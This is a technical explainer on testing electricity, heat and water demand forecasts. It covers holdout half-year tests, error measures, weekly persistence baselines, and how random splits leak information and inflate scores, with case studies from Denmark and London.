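# Testing energy and water demand forecasts on a held-out final half-year

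## Demand through the year and the parts of a forecasting test

Demand forecasting for electricity, heat and water means estimating how much customers will draw from a network over the coming hours, days or weeks. Engineers also call this amount the load. A forecasting model learns from past load, usually together with the calendar and the weather. Before a utility relies on such a model, it needs to know how large the model's errors are on days that were not used to fit it. The usual method is to hold back part of the record, often the last 26 weeks, fit the model on the rest, and score its forecasts on the part held back. Demand patterns differ between July, October and January, so the choice of weeks affects the score.

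### Who uses the forecasts

Most operational forecasts reach a day or a week ahead. Transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grid, must continuously match generation to load, and they use day-ahead forecasts to decide which generators to run in each hour. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with one such operator, MISO, whose territory covers 15 US states and about 42 million people. In *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand*, Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues (2018) forecast the load on 100 feeders, or local low-voltage lines, in the English town of Bracknell. Most served a few dozen homes. Network companies want forecasts at this level partly to plan when to charge and discharge batteries.

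District heating companies pipe hot water from central plants to buildings. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting using Time-Frequency Representations*, Ramachandran, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write that these companies use short-term forecasts to schedule boilers, gas engines and heat pumps, to lower the supply temperature when they can (which cuts losses in the pipes), and to plan fuel purchases and energy trading.

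Water utilities use demand forecasts mainly to run pumps and manage storage. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel (2020), in *Probabilistic Multi-Step-Ahead Short-Term Water Demand Forecasting with Lasso*, point out that a utility with a good forecast can time its pumping to suit electricity prices. Utilities typically plan pumping for the next 24 hours, but the difference between working days and holidays still matters for the rest of the week. For that reason, Alvisi, Franchini and colleagues (2025), in *Battle of Water Demand Forecasting*, scored the first day and the following six days separately. Their paper reports a competition in which 31 teams forecast demand in ten district metered areas (DMAs) in north-east Italy. A DMA is a closed-off part of a network in which the utility measures all the water or heat that goes in.

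### How demand moves through the day, the week and the year

The US Energy Information Administration's *Hourly electricity consumption varies throughout the day and across seasons* (2020) describes the national pattern of electricity load. Load is lowest each day at around 5 a.m. and is lower at weekends than on working days. It is generally highest in summer, when it climbs with the temperature to a single peak at 5 or 6 p.m. Winter days usually have a morning peak and an evening peak. Load is lowest in spring and autumn because buildings need little heating or cooling.

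The summer peak comes from air conditioning, which 87% of US homes have. Where homes lack it, demand does not rise in hot weather. In Bracknell, for example, Haben and colleagues found no rise in demand in warm periods. Across their feeders, the correlation between load and temperature averaged only -0.14 over the full hourly series. It averaged -0.47 when they took each hour of the day separately, presumably because the daily rhythm of use no longer masked the effect of cold.

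Heat demand follows outdoor temperature much more closely. Ramachandran and colleagues compared the two hour by hour in three districts of Brønderslev, a Danish town, from 2016 to 2019. The Spearman correlation, which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, lay between -0.907 and -0.914. Much of this correlation comes from slow changes that demand and temperature share. When the researchers split both series into a trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder, the trends were still very strongly correlated, but the remainders were only weakly to moderately correlated. A model can therefore predict much of heat demand from roughly how cold the season is, but the irregular hour-to-hour changes are harder to predict.

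Water demand has a weaker yearly cycle, and it depends more on who lives in the district. Kley-Holsteg and Ziel studied a supplier in western Germany with around a million customers and found only a weak seasonal pattern, with high demand in April and low demand in November. They suggest that the agricultural growing season explains it. *Weather Effects on Daily Water Use in New York City*, which covers 1982 to 1991, found that weather had little effect on demand in winter. Above a daily average of 78°F (about 26°C), demand rose linearly with temperature, and summer rain lowered demand.

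A heatwave can push demand far above its usual level for the date. Yorkshire Water (2026) reported demand of 1.485 billion litres on 23 June 2026, 150 million litres (about 11%) above the average for the time of year. It attributed the rise to paddling pools, garden watering and extra showers. Thames Water's *Red hot temperatures* describes another hot spell, in which daily household use rose by 30% on average. Rain has the opposite effect. Two of the Italian districts in the competition were residential areas in the countryside with large gardens and pools. Demand there dropped on rainy days in the July test week, and most of the 31 entries overestimated it.

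The weekly pattern also varies from place to place. In two Italian districts near a port, demand fell clearly at weekends, when most industrial work stops. For the German supplier, demand on Mondays and Fridays was between that of a full working day and a weekend day.

In the transitional seasons, spring and autumn, demand moves between its winter and summer patterns and can show both within a few days. On the grid of the US operator PJM, spring mornings still look like winter ones, with demand rising steeply from about 5 a.m., according to PJM's *How Energy Use Varies with the Seasons*. US demand can be particularly volatile in these months, when temperatures swing, according to an EIA text that CleanTechnica reposted as *Hourly Electric Grid Monitor for USA* (2022). So demand isn't necessarily easiest to forecast in spring and autumn, even though load is lowest then.

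*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compares operating conditions in a heat network using three weeks of 2024: the coldest, the hottest, and the one in which the temperature varied most, which represents transitional operation. In that last week, in April, the temperature ranged from 0.4°C to 24.6°C. A building may need heating at dawn and none in the afternoon during such a week.

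### Training, validation and test data

The design of the test is easiest to follow on dates. In a study of water demand in Brønderslev, Ramachandran, Neergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Water Demand Forecasting of District Metered Areas through Learned Consumer Representations*, used records up to the end of 2019, kept the last 26 weeks for the test and used 10% of the earlier data for validation. Suppose that a district has hourly readings for exactly two years, from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019. The same recipe then gives this division, if the validation data come from the end of the earlier period:

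| Data | Dates | Days | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 January 2018 to 8 May 2019 | 493 | Fit the model |
| Validation | 9 May to 2 July 2019 | 55 | Choose its settings and decide when to stop fitting |
| Test | 3 July to 31 December 2019 | 182 | Score it at the end |

The forecast origin is the moment when the model makes a forecast, and the model may use only data up to that moment. For one forecast in the test period, the origin is midnight at the start of Monday 15 July 2019. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Here, a 24-hour horizon covers that Monday, and a 168-hour horizon runs to the end of Sunday 21 July. The lookback window is the stretch of past load that the model takes as input for a forecast. With a window of 168 hours, the input is the load from Monday 8 July to Sunday 14 July. The origin and the window then move forward one day at a time, so the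 test period yields 182 day-ahead forecasts.

Training sets the model's internal parameters once, using 493 days of data. The lookback window contains only the recent data the model uses as input, and it changes with every forecast.

Starting a forecast at midnight is convenient for researchers, but operators often have to commit to one earlier. MISO judges its day-ahead forecasts by the one it produces at 2 p.m. the day before. Triebe and colleagues therefore forecast 33 hours ahead, covering the nine hours left in the current day and the 24 hours of the next, and scored only those 24. Starting at midnight makes the task easier because the model has the whole previous day as input, so two published scores for "day-ahead" forecasts may be for different tasks.

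### Measuring the error

Write $y_i$ for the actual demand in hour $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, $n$ for the number of hours and $\bar{y}$ for the mean actual demand over those hours. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in the units of the demand itself:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i-\hat{y}_i\right|$$

An MAE of 5 litres per second is poor for a village and excellent for a city. The normalised error (nMAE) removes the difference in size by dividing by mean demand:

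$$\text{nMAE} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar{y}}$$

*Extreme Low-State Quantized Transformer for Electricity-Load Forecasting* (2026) divides a related measure, the root-mean-square error, by mean load for the same reason. In the Italian water competition, the average MAE of the entries was below 10% of mean inflow in all but a few cases, and this percentage tended to be smaller in districts with a larger inflow.

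The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the demand in its own hour, which gives a percentage error $p_i$, and only then takes the average:

$$p_i = 100\cdot\frac{|\hat{y}_i-y_i|}{y_i},\qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n}$$

The order of these steps matters a lot when demand is low. Suppose a district draws 40 cubic metres at 8 a.m. and 2 cubic metres at 3 a.m., and the forecast is off by 1 cubic metre both times. The MAE is 1 cubic metre and mean demand is 21, so the nMAE is about 4.8%. The percentage errors are 2.5% and 50%, so the MAPE is about 26%, nearly all of it from the 3 a.m. error. If demand in any hour is zero, the MAPE is undefined.

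Triebe and colleagues dropped the MAPE for individual grid nodes because many of the loads were close to zero. Ramachandran and colleagues warned that it is unstable but kept it for heat, because a relative error allows some comparison between winter and summer even though demand differs so much between them. Their argument is reasonable, but a miss that is negligible in January counts heavily in July, when the same miss is a much larger share of demand.

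The choice of error measure can change which model scores better, so a single measure can make a result look more settled than it is. In one semi-urban district of the Brønderslev water study, the new model had a lower MAPE than the older network it was meant to improve on (40.27% against 41.85%) but a higher MAE (13.52 against 13.17 litres per hour).

### Weekly persistence, the minimum to beat

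An error figure means little without something to set it against. The usual yardstick is weekly persistence, which repeats the same hour of the previous week. For an origin $t$ and any horizon $h$ of up to 168 hours, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-168}$$

In the example, the forecast for Monday 15 July is a copy of Monday 8 July. The rule needs no fitting, and for horizons of up to a week it never needs a value from after the origin. Repeating the previous day is less convenient because the current day isn't over at 2 p.m., so the simple baseline at MISO went back 48 hours. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also uses weekly persistence as a baseline, and describes it as preserving the daily and weekly cycles but leaving out every outside influence, including weather. The baseline should do worst when one week is much warmer or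 colder than the last, as often happens in spring and autumn.

Even so, weekly persistence is harder to beat than it looks. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) tested two Chronos models, large pretrained networks that forecast a new series without further fitting, on hourly electricity load, with 30 test cases at each horizon. A day ahead, each model clearly beat weekly persistence in 23 cases. A week ahead, one did so in 21 and the other in 18. Four of the 30 cases come from an unusual meter whose readings matched the previous week's in 99.4% of hours, so a model has almost no room to improve on weekly persistence there.

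The Italian competition used a similar rule as its benchmark, forecasting each hour's demand as the average for the same hour over the previous four weeks. This benchmark would have placed 12th, ahead of about two-thirds of the teams.

Beating weekly persistence is only a minimum, since another simple rule may do better. For one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, in the last quarter of 2017, ChandraMohan measured an MAE of 921.0 for weekly persistence and 543.8 for one of the Chronos models, which is 41% lower. But a simple rule chosen on the validation data, from candidates that also included repeating the last day, had an MAE of 607.4, and the Chronos model improved on that by only 10.5%. For heat, the previous day may well be a stronger reference than the previous week. In Brønderslev, heat demand correlated at about 0.97 with its value 24 hours earlier and at about 0.92 with its value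 a week earlier.

### Three ways to divide the data

A random split assigns hours, days or windows to training or test at random, whatever their date. The score usually comes out too good because near-copies of the test hours end up in the training data. A final-block test, like the one in the table above, takes all its test data from one unbroken stretch at the end of the series, later than all the training and validation data. Rolling-origin evaluation scores forecasts from many successive origins, and in its full form the developer refits the model as the origin moves forward.

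## Why a random split gives too good a score

The number of near-copies that a random split puts into the training data depends on how the developer cuts the record into windows. For the usual choices, this number is large and easy to work out.

### Counting the shared hours

A window with a lookback of $L$ hours and a horizon of $H$ hours covers $L+H$ consecutive hours. If a second window has its origin $d$ hours later, with $d < L+H$, the two share $L+H-d$ hours. The week-long lookback and 24-hour horizon of the earlier example give windows of 192 hours. Two such windows with origins an hour apart share 191 hours, or 99.5%. Windows of this length have no hours in common only if their origins are at least eight days apart.

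Developers often place an origin at every hour, because that yields 24 times as many training examples as one origin a day. Suppose they then assign each window by chance, with a probability of 80% for training and 20% for test. One of the test windows has its origin at midnight at the start of Monday 15 July 2019, and one of its targets (the values to forecast) is the load from 8 to 9 a.m. The same hour is a target in every window with an origin between 9 a.m. on Sunday and 8 a.m. on Monday, which makes 24 windows including the test window. The hour is absent from the training targets only if the other 23 all went to the test set too. The chance of that is

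$$0.2^{23}\approx 8\times 10^{-17}$$

so in practice it never happens. On average, about 18 of the 23 are training windows. For a test share $q$ and hourly origins the chance is $q^{H-1}$, so a longer horizon makes it smaller still.

The training targets therefore include the load at 8 a.m. on 15 July about 18 times, and their inputs are the test window's inputs shifted by a few hours. A flexible model, such as a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, can nearly store these examples. Its forecast for the test window then partly repeats stored values, so the error is smaller than it would be for a day outside the record. A chronological split has this overlap only at the boundary between the periods, where the developer can leave a gap, or embargo.

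The overlap is simple enough to report next to a score. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), a paper on classifiers of sensor data, gives a formula for the inputs alone, in which windows of length $L$ that start $s$ readings apart share $(L-s)/L$ of their readings. Windows of 700 readings at a step of one therefore overlap by 99.86%. Across the paper's 1,306 runs with random splits, precision tended to rise with the overlap, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, and some of it may reflect the larger training sets that small steps produce. The researchers publish a random-split figure only with its overlap, and only as an upper bound.

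### Test days surrounded by training days

Using one window a day removes the shared targets, because each hour is then a target in only one window. Neighbouring days are still alike, though. Under a random 80/20 split, a test day has a 96% chance of having a training day next to it and a 64% chance of having one on each side. The remaining 4% (0.2²) is the chance that the day before and the day after are both in the test set.

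A random split inflates the score by letting the model train on days after the test day. If the test day falls in the middle of a heatwave, for instance, the model can learn from the later days of the same heatwave. Training on the day before does no harm, since the lookback window contains that day's load in real operation as well.

A random split inflates the score more when neighbouring days are more alike. Heat demand in Brønderslev follows the previous day's very closely, but demand in single homes is more erratic. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, Neupane (2026) used daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, and showed for three of them how the correlation between two days' demand weakens as the days get further apart. In two homes it stayed near 0.5 for days up to two weeks apart and was still about 0.25 at 60 days. In the third, which used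 the least electricity, it was between 0.1 and 0.3 throughout. A random split should therefore inflate the score of a model of a whole heat network more than that of a model of the third home.

Training one model on several districts gives information another way to leak from the test days into training. If the developer shuffles all the district-days together, the test day is usually in the training data for some other district, with the same weather and holidays. With ten districts and 20% of district-days held out, the chance that none of the other nine has that date in training is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall at weather stations in Bangladesh, indicates how valuable such information is. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen wet day above a randomly chosen dry one (0.5 is pure chance). Adding the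 average rainfall at all other stations on the target day to a model that had only calendar inputs raised its AUC in a chronological test from 0.849 to 0.921. That average is not available in advance, but a random split supplies much the same information.

A random split also tests only how well the model fills gaps, because every test date lies among training dates from the same season of the same year. In the two-year record from January 2018 to December 2019, a random split of the days would leave about 22 training days within two weeks of 15 July 2019. With the chronological split, the last training day is 8 May 2019, 68 days before 15 July, and the only July in the training data is that of 2018. The last test day, 31 December, is 237 days after the last training day.

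Suppose a new housing estate joins the district in June 2019 and raises demand by 5%. With a random split, most of the days after the change are training days, so the model fits the new level and scores well on the test days that follow the change. If a utility had fitted the model in May, the model could have adjusted to the change only through the recent data in its lookback window.

Calendar inputs make gap-filling easier, because a flexible model can use the date to look up what happened around that time. *RainCheck* includes a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, with station and date as its only inputs. Its AUC under a random split was 0.889. Excluding models given the other stations' rainfall on the target day, no model reached that score in the chronological test, and even those that used the previous week's rainfall scored no higher than 0.879. Someone who saw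 only the random-split scores would conclude that the date predicts tomorrow's rain better than recent rain does. Load models, which nearly always have calendar inputs, can have the same problem whenever those inputs identify a particular week of a particular year.

### How large the difference is

Few studies seem to have scored the same load or water model under both designs and published both figures. The closest is *Time Series Data Splitting for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Hasanov, Wolter and Glende, 2022). It tested a linear regression and an ensemble of decision trees on electric load, using a standard holdout and a variant of time-series cross-validation, which keeps the data in date order. The time-ordered design removed one model's overfitting and improved its performance, but slightly lowered the other's accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because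 changing the design altered the training data as well as the scoring.

More recent load studies treat the data split as something that must be held constant. Xing and Kaheh (2026) write that data partitioning is one of several preparation choices that can dominate the reported accuracy of a load model. *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) tests on the final year without shuffling the data, and warns that scores from different splits may not be comparable. In *Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting with Alternative Cross Validation Approaches*, Eşki and Kaya (2025) applied combinatorial purged cross-validation, a method from high-frequency trading that deletes training data overlapping with the test data, to nine years of hourly Turkish load. None of these studies reports how much a random split overstates accuracy for load forecasts.

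Studies in other fields do measure how much a random split raises the score. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) predicts the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from readings taken every second, and splits the same records 80:20, once at random and once by date. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) forecasts daily temperature with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on about four years of data. *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, forecasts daily air quality in Los Angeles with a linear model whose main inputs are the values of recent days. The table gives the scores. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the actual values that the forecasts account for. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting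 the mean, and negative for worse ones.

| Quantity | Model | Measure | Random split | Chronological split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's fuel use, every second | Random forest | $R^2$ | 0.99 | -0.36 | Chittamuru and colleagues |
| Same | XGBoost (decision trees) | $R^2$ | 0.98 | -0.10 | Chittamuru and colleagues |
| Same | Ridge regression (linear) | $R^2$ | 0.80 | 0.84 | Chittamuru and colleagues |
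| Daily rainfall | Random forest, station and date only | $R^2$ | 0.19 | 0.08 | *RainCheck* |
| Daily temperature | LSTM | RMSE | 1.63 | 1.78 | Albelali and Ahmed |
| Daily air quality | Linear regression | MAE | 15.4 | 16.4 | Stanford MSE 125 |

The ship study is the extreme case, and its most useful finding is that the two tests ranked the models differently. In the random split, the random forest had a typical error (RMSE) of 17 litres per hour, against 77 for ridge regression. In the chronological test, the figures were 188 and 65. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, because the RMSE hardly varied from one draw to the next. These numbers shouldn't be applied to load, however, because consecutive seconds are far more alike than consecutive hours, and Chittamuru and colleagues expect the effect to be comparatively small for daily records. Their record also covers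 less than a year, so the chronological test fell in months that had no counterpart in the training data. Part of the random forest's increase in error must therefore come from new conditions.

The gaps in the two daily series are much smaller, with the chronological error about 9% higher for temperature and 6% higher for air quality. Even these gaps have several causes. The last 20% of four years is under ten months, so the chronological test of the temperature model covered a different mix of seasons from the random one. The air-quality model had 723 training days for the chronological test and 1,151 for the random one. Its $R^2$ was higher in the chronological test (0.686, against 0.664 in the random one), since $R^2$ also depends on how much the test period varies.

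*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares a time-ordered evaluation with one that uses training sets of the same sizes but shuffles the rows, so any difference between the two is due to time order and not the amount of training data. There was no difference on exchange rates. A developer with a load record could run the same control with little extra work.

A utility most needs to know whether the estimated error matches the model's later error. *EasyResearch* (2026) checks this on 15 time series. Shuffled cross-validation, which repeats a random split so that every observation is in the test set once, underestimated the selected model's later error by an average of 19%. Scores on the final period had an average bias of no more than 1.5%. But a typical single estimate was off by a factor of nearly 1.5 under either method, and with only 15 series the difference in bias was not statistically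 significant ($p=0.1$).

Five of the series were random walks, in which each change is unpredictable and no forecast beats repeating the last value. Shuffled cross-validation selected a machine-learning model for each of the five, with an estimated error 20% below the model's actual error. All five models did worse than repeating the last value. For load, the comparable risk is buying a complicated model that does no better than weekly persistence.

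### When shuffled cross-validation is valid

As a well-known exception, shuffling is valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided that the errors are uncorrelated. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed this for standard K-fold cross-validation in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. In this method, the developer divides the data at random into K parts and fits the model K times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. In their simulations and in a real example, the method compared well with a test on the end of the series.

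To see why, write the series as

$$y_t = g(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})+\varepsilon_t$$

where $g$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_t$ the error. Neighbouring examples share many values, but the model already has those values as inputs. The only unknown in $y_t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, and if $\varepsilon_t$ is unrelated to the errors around it, having the neighbours in the training data is no help. If the model leaves something out, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, and a flexible model can exploit that.

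Shuffling then has an advantage, because every observation is used for both training and testing. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends it for short series under these conditions. It adds that the series must be stationary, meaning that its average level and variability don't change over time. It also says that shuffling is usually unsuitable for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from hour to hour.

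A typical load model breaks these conditions in several ways. It usually has weather inputs, so it isn't purely autoregressive. If temperature is the only one, the model misses wind, cloud and rain, whose effects last for hours or days, so its errors are correlated as well. Load also isn't stationary. In the Erbil homes, average use was 27% above the yearly average in January and 22% below it in July, and the median home's use fell from about 24 kWh a day in 2021 and 2022 to about 21 in 2024. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* allows removing a regular trend and seasonal cycle first and shuffling only the remainder. That works for changes regular enough to describe in advance, but not for an abrupt shift that has yet to happen.

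The horizon matters too, because even a perfect model fails the condition when its forecasts overlap. Suppose an unexpected cold front arrives at noon on Monday. Every day-ahead forecast made that morning underestimates heat demand for the afternoon, so the errors from neighbouring origins are nearly the same. With hourly origins, a random split puts about 80% of those forecasts in the training data and the rest in the test data. Using one origin a day avoids this particular problem.

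In *Forecasting* (2020), Bergmeir notes that the result holds especially for models that overfit, since these leave no pattern in their errors. Yet in the ship study, shuffling improved the flexible models' scores most. This is probably because the fuel models used the ship's speed and surroundings but not its recent fuel use. Any slow influence missing from those inputs would stay in the errors, and the decision trees could pick it up from readings a second earlier or later.

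Developers can check the errors with the Ljung-Box test, which combines the correlations between errors up to $m$ steps apart:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of errors and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart. A large $Q$ means that the errors are correlated. *CVar*, a function by Caceres and Hyndman for the statistical language R, includes this test in shuffled cross-validation, with $m=24$ as the default. For hourly load, 24 lags cover only one day, but a missed weekly pattern shows most clearly at 168 hours, so the developer should raise $m$. In long records, even small correlations can make a model fail the test. With a year of hourly errors and 24 lags, correlations of 0.05 at two of the lags are enough to fail it at the usual 5% level, so few hourly load models will pass.

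Even uncorrelated errors don't make shuffling exactly right. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, splits the squared error on a left-out observation $i$ into three terms:

$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2=\varepsilon_i^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})\,\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2$$

In this formula $\mu_i$ is the predictable part of $y_i$, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ is the forecast from a model fitted without observation $i$. The $\varepsilon_i^2$ term is the same for every model, so the comparison should depend only on $(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2$. That requires the middle term to average to zero, which it generally doesn't in a time series. $\varepsilon_i$ is part of $y_i$, and $y_i$ is an input for later training observations, so the fitted model depends on $\varepsilon_i$. The resulting bias differs between models and can change which one scores best.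 It shrinks as the record grows, so it is probably small for several years of hourly load. It is zero for the last observation, because all the training data are earlier.

When errors are correlated, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) proposes leaving the observations on either side of each test point out of the training data. This reduces the overlap between training and test data, but the training data still come from both before and after the test point.

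### Interleaved splits

Some researchers reject the chronological split because of the seasons. *kPF-AE-LSTM* (Sen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) forecasts net load, the power a building draws from the grid after its own solar panels have covered part of its use. The data cover 198 buildings from September 2018 to December 2020. A house with solar panels has a net load close to zero in summer and much like that of other houses in winter. Sen and colleagues feared that training on the first 75% of the record would fit the model mostly to one season, such as summer, so they assigned three windows to training and the next one to the test, and repeated this through the whole record.

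The worry that a chronological split would leave a season out of the training data seems overstated for the paper's own data. The first 75% of its 28 months runs from September 2018 to May 2020 and contains every season at least once. The test would have covered June to December 2020, which is close to a final half-year. The argument is much stronger for a record of a year or less, where a chronological split has to leave out part of the year.

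Their version also has the overlap problem. In the diagram of the method, each window covers three time steps and starts one step after the previous one. The fourth window is used for testing and covers steps 4 to 6. The third and fifth windows are used for training and cover steps 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so every value in the test window is also in the training data. This design guarantees that a test window has such neighbours in the training data, whereas a random split only makes it very likely.

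Longer blocks reduce the problem but leave fewer origins for training. Suppose the origins are daily, the windows are the same 192 hours, and each cycle has three training weeks and one test week. Keeping training windows from sharing any hour with a test window means dropping the seven origins on each side of every test week. Of the 28 origins in a cycle, seven are then used for testing, 14 are unused and only seven are left for training.

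On a two-year record, this cycle gives 26 test weeks, as many as a final half-year, but spreads them over all the seasons of both years. This helps when comparing how two models perform in winter and in spring on a short record. However, the training data include weeks from after each test week. If demand shifts permanently, the training data include weeks from soon after the shift, so the score doesn't measure how well a model fitted before it would have performed. Chittamuru and colleagues make the same objection to K-fold cross-validation with unshuffled blocks, which they class as only partly time-aware because every block except the last is scored by a model fitted partly to later data. An interleaved score suits tasks that consist of filling gaps, such as estimating readings that a faulty meter failed to record.

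## Choosing the final half-year and the history before it

A final-block test needs a cut date, the first day of the test period. An earlier cut date gives a longer test and a shorter history. The cut date and the last day of the record also determine which months the score covers. The Brønderslev water study, whose method the two-year example above follows, shows these effects well because its records are short.

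### The water study in Brønderslev

Ramachandran and colleagues forecast the next 24 hours of water demand in four district metered areas. Area A is rural. Two of its 159 meters have a cycle of about 45 days, which the researchers traced to a poultry farm whose flocks take six to eight weeks to grow. Area B is semi-urban and includes a corporate office that uses almost no water from Friday evening to Monday morning. Area C is small and rural. The fourth area, which the researchers call the control, is urban and mostly residential. They included it to show how demand evens out when many customers are added together.

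All four records end on 31 December 2019 but start on different dates, so the same 182 test days, which begin on 3 July, make up a different share of each record.

| Area | Meters | Record starts | Days in record | Days before the test | Share before the test | Share in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 159 | 1 September 2017 | 852 | 670 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| B | 210 | 1 September 2017 | 852 | 670 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
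| C | 67 | 1 January 2018 | 730 | 548 | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| Control | 1,286 | 1 March 2018 | 671 | 489 | 72.9% | 27.1% |

The paper puts the test weeks at 72% to 78% of the data. Those figures must be the share before the test, because if the 182 test days made up that much of the data, only 51 to 71 days would remain for fitting the model.

Ramachandran and colleagues chose these weeks so that the test would cover summer, winter and a transitional season. If summer means June to August, autumn September to November and winter December to February, the 182 days include 60 days of summer, 91 of autumn and 31 of winter, all of them in December. The test therefore covers all three seasons, but the published score reflects autumn more than summer or winter and doesn't measure how well the forecasts do from January to June.

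Researchers also choose where the record ends. For the heat study in the same town, the group had data up to November 2020 but dropped that year to exclude the effects of the pandemic. A 26-week test ending on 30 November 2020 would have started on 2 June and included no winter.

The history before the cut also covers the months unevenly. In area C and the control, July to December occurs only once, in 2018. In areas A and B, September to December occurs twice but July and August only once. January to June, which the test leaves out, occurs twice in areas A, B and C. A model for area C therefore has half as much history for the months it is tested on as for the rest of the year. If the summer of 2018 was unusually dry or wet, the history contains no other summer for comparison.

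The researchers compared a new model with ARIMA, an LSTM and a wavelet CNN. ARIMA is a classical statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and errors. The wavelet CNN turns each input series into an image of its fast and slow fluctuations and processes it with the kind of network used for pictures. The new model adds the separate demand of groups of similar customers, which the researchers found partly from each meter's average week over the entire record, including the test weeks. The table gives the MAPE on the 26 test weeks, in percent.

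| Model | Area A | Area B | Area C | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 42.36 | 92.05 | 43.57 | 59.67 |
| LSTM | 43.80 | 82.41 | 31.49 | 12.98 |
| Wavelet CNN | 26.76 | 41.85 | 17.43 | 8.48 |
| New model | 21.86 | 40.27 | 16.95 | 8.40 |

The paper's headline improvement of 4.9% is in percentage points. The error in area A fell from 26.76% to 21.86%, a relative reduction of 18%. The gain was 1.58 points in area B, 0.48 in area C and 0.08 in the control. The error depended far more on the area than on which of the two best models was used. The new model's error was nearly five times as large in area B as in the control, and the researchers attribute much of the error in area B to the office.

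A long test also covers more repetitions of cycles unrelated to the seasons. The researchers link the gain in area A to the farm's 45-day cycle, which occurs about four times in the 26 weeks but would have occurred only about once in a six-week test. Four cycles at a single farm are still few, and the gain might disappear if the farm changed its schedule.

The table doesn't include a weekly persistence forecast, so readers can't tell whether an error of 40% in area B is good. Persistence would copy the office's empty weekends and might do quite well there. The scale of the MAE, given in litres per hour, is also unclear. In the control, the new model's MAE is 0.94 and its MAPE is 8.40%, which implies an average demand of about 11 litres per hour. That is plausible for one home but not for 1,286, so the figures are probably averages per meter. ARIMA's MAE in the control is 86.74, nearly eight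 times that average demand, although its MAPE is below 60%. Its MAE is probably on a different scale, so only the MAPE can be used to compare all four models.

### Scores from other parts of the year

The water study has one test period, so it can't show whether January to June would have given a different score. A study of household electricity in London can suggest how large such a difference may be. Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, randomly formed 20 groups of 50 households from smart-meter data and forecast each group's load for the next day, starting at midnight. They tested on each quarter of 2013 in turn and trained on the other three.

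They tested three neural networks: an LSTM, a newer variant called xLSTM, and a Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. They compared these with weekly persistence and with k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which forecasts an hour's load as a weighted average of the 40 most similar past hours. The table shows each model's nMAE in percent, averaged over the 20 groups. The last two columns are simple averages of two quarters.

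| Model | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly persistence | 14.02 | 14.54 | 11.89 | 12.79 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| KNN | 13.70 | 14.12 | 11.96 | 12.59 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| xLSTM | 12.25 | 12.41 | 10.40 | 11.56 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| LSTM | 12.48 | 12.13 | 10.56 | 11.56 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Transformer | 11.73 | 12.00 | 10.03 | 11.20 | 11.9 | 10.6 |

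The Transformer's average nMAE over the whole year is 11.2%. A test on July to December would have given about 10.6%, and a test on January to June about 11.9%, a relative increase of 12%. A true half-year nMAE gives more weight to the quarter with the higher load, but this changes the figures only slightly. Every model did better in the second half of the year.

Only the October to December test used training data entirely from before the test period. For the January to March test, the researchers trained on April to December, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The record was too short to put 12 months of training data before each quarter. The scores for the first three quarters may therefore be somewhat too good, but this can't explain why errors were higher in the first half of the year. Weekly persistence, which has no training data, also had about 16% higher error in that half, so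 the weeks themselves were harder to forecast.

Moosbrugger and colleagues describe the results as consistent across the year and conclude that the last quarter is a representative test. The Transformer's average error supports this, since it was 11.20% in the last quarter, almost exactly the yearly figure. The Transformer also had the lowest error in every quarter, so a developer would have chosen it whichever quarter was the test.

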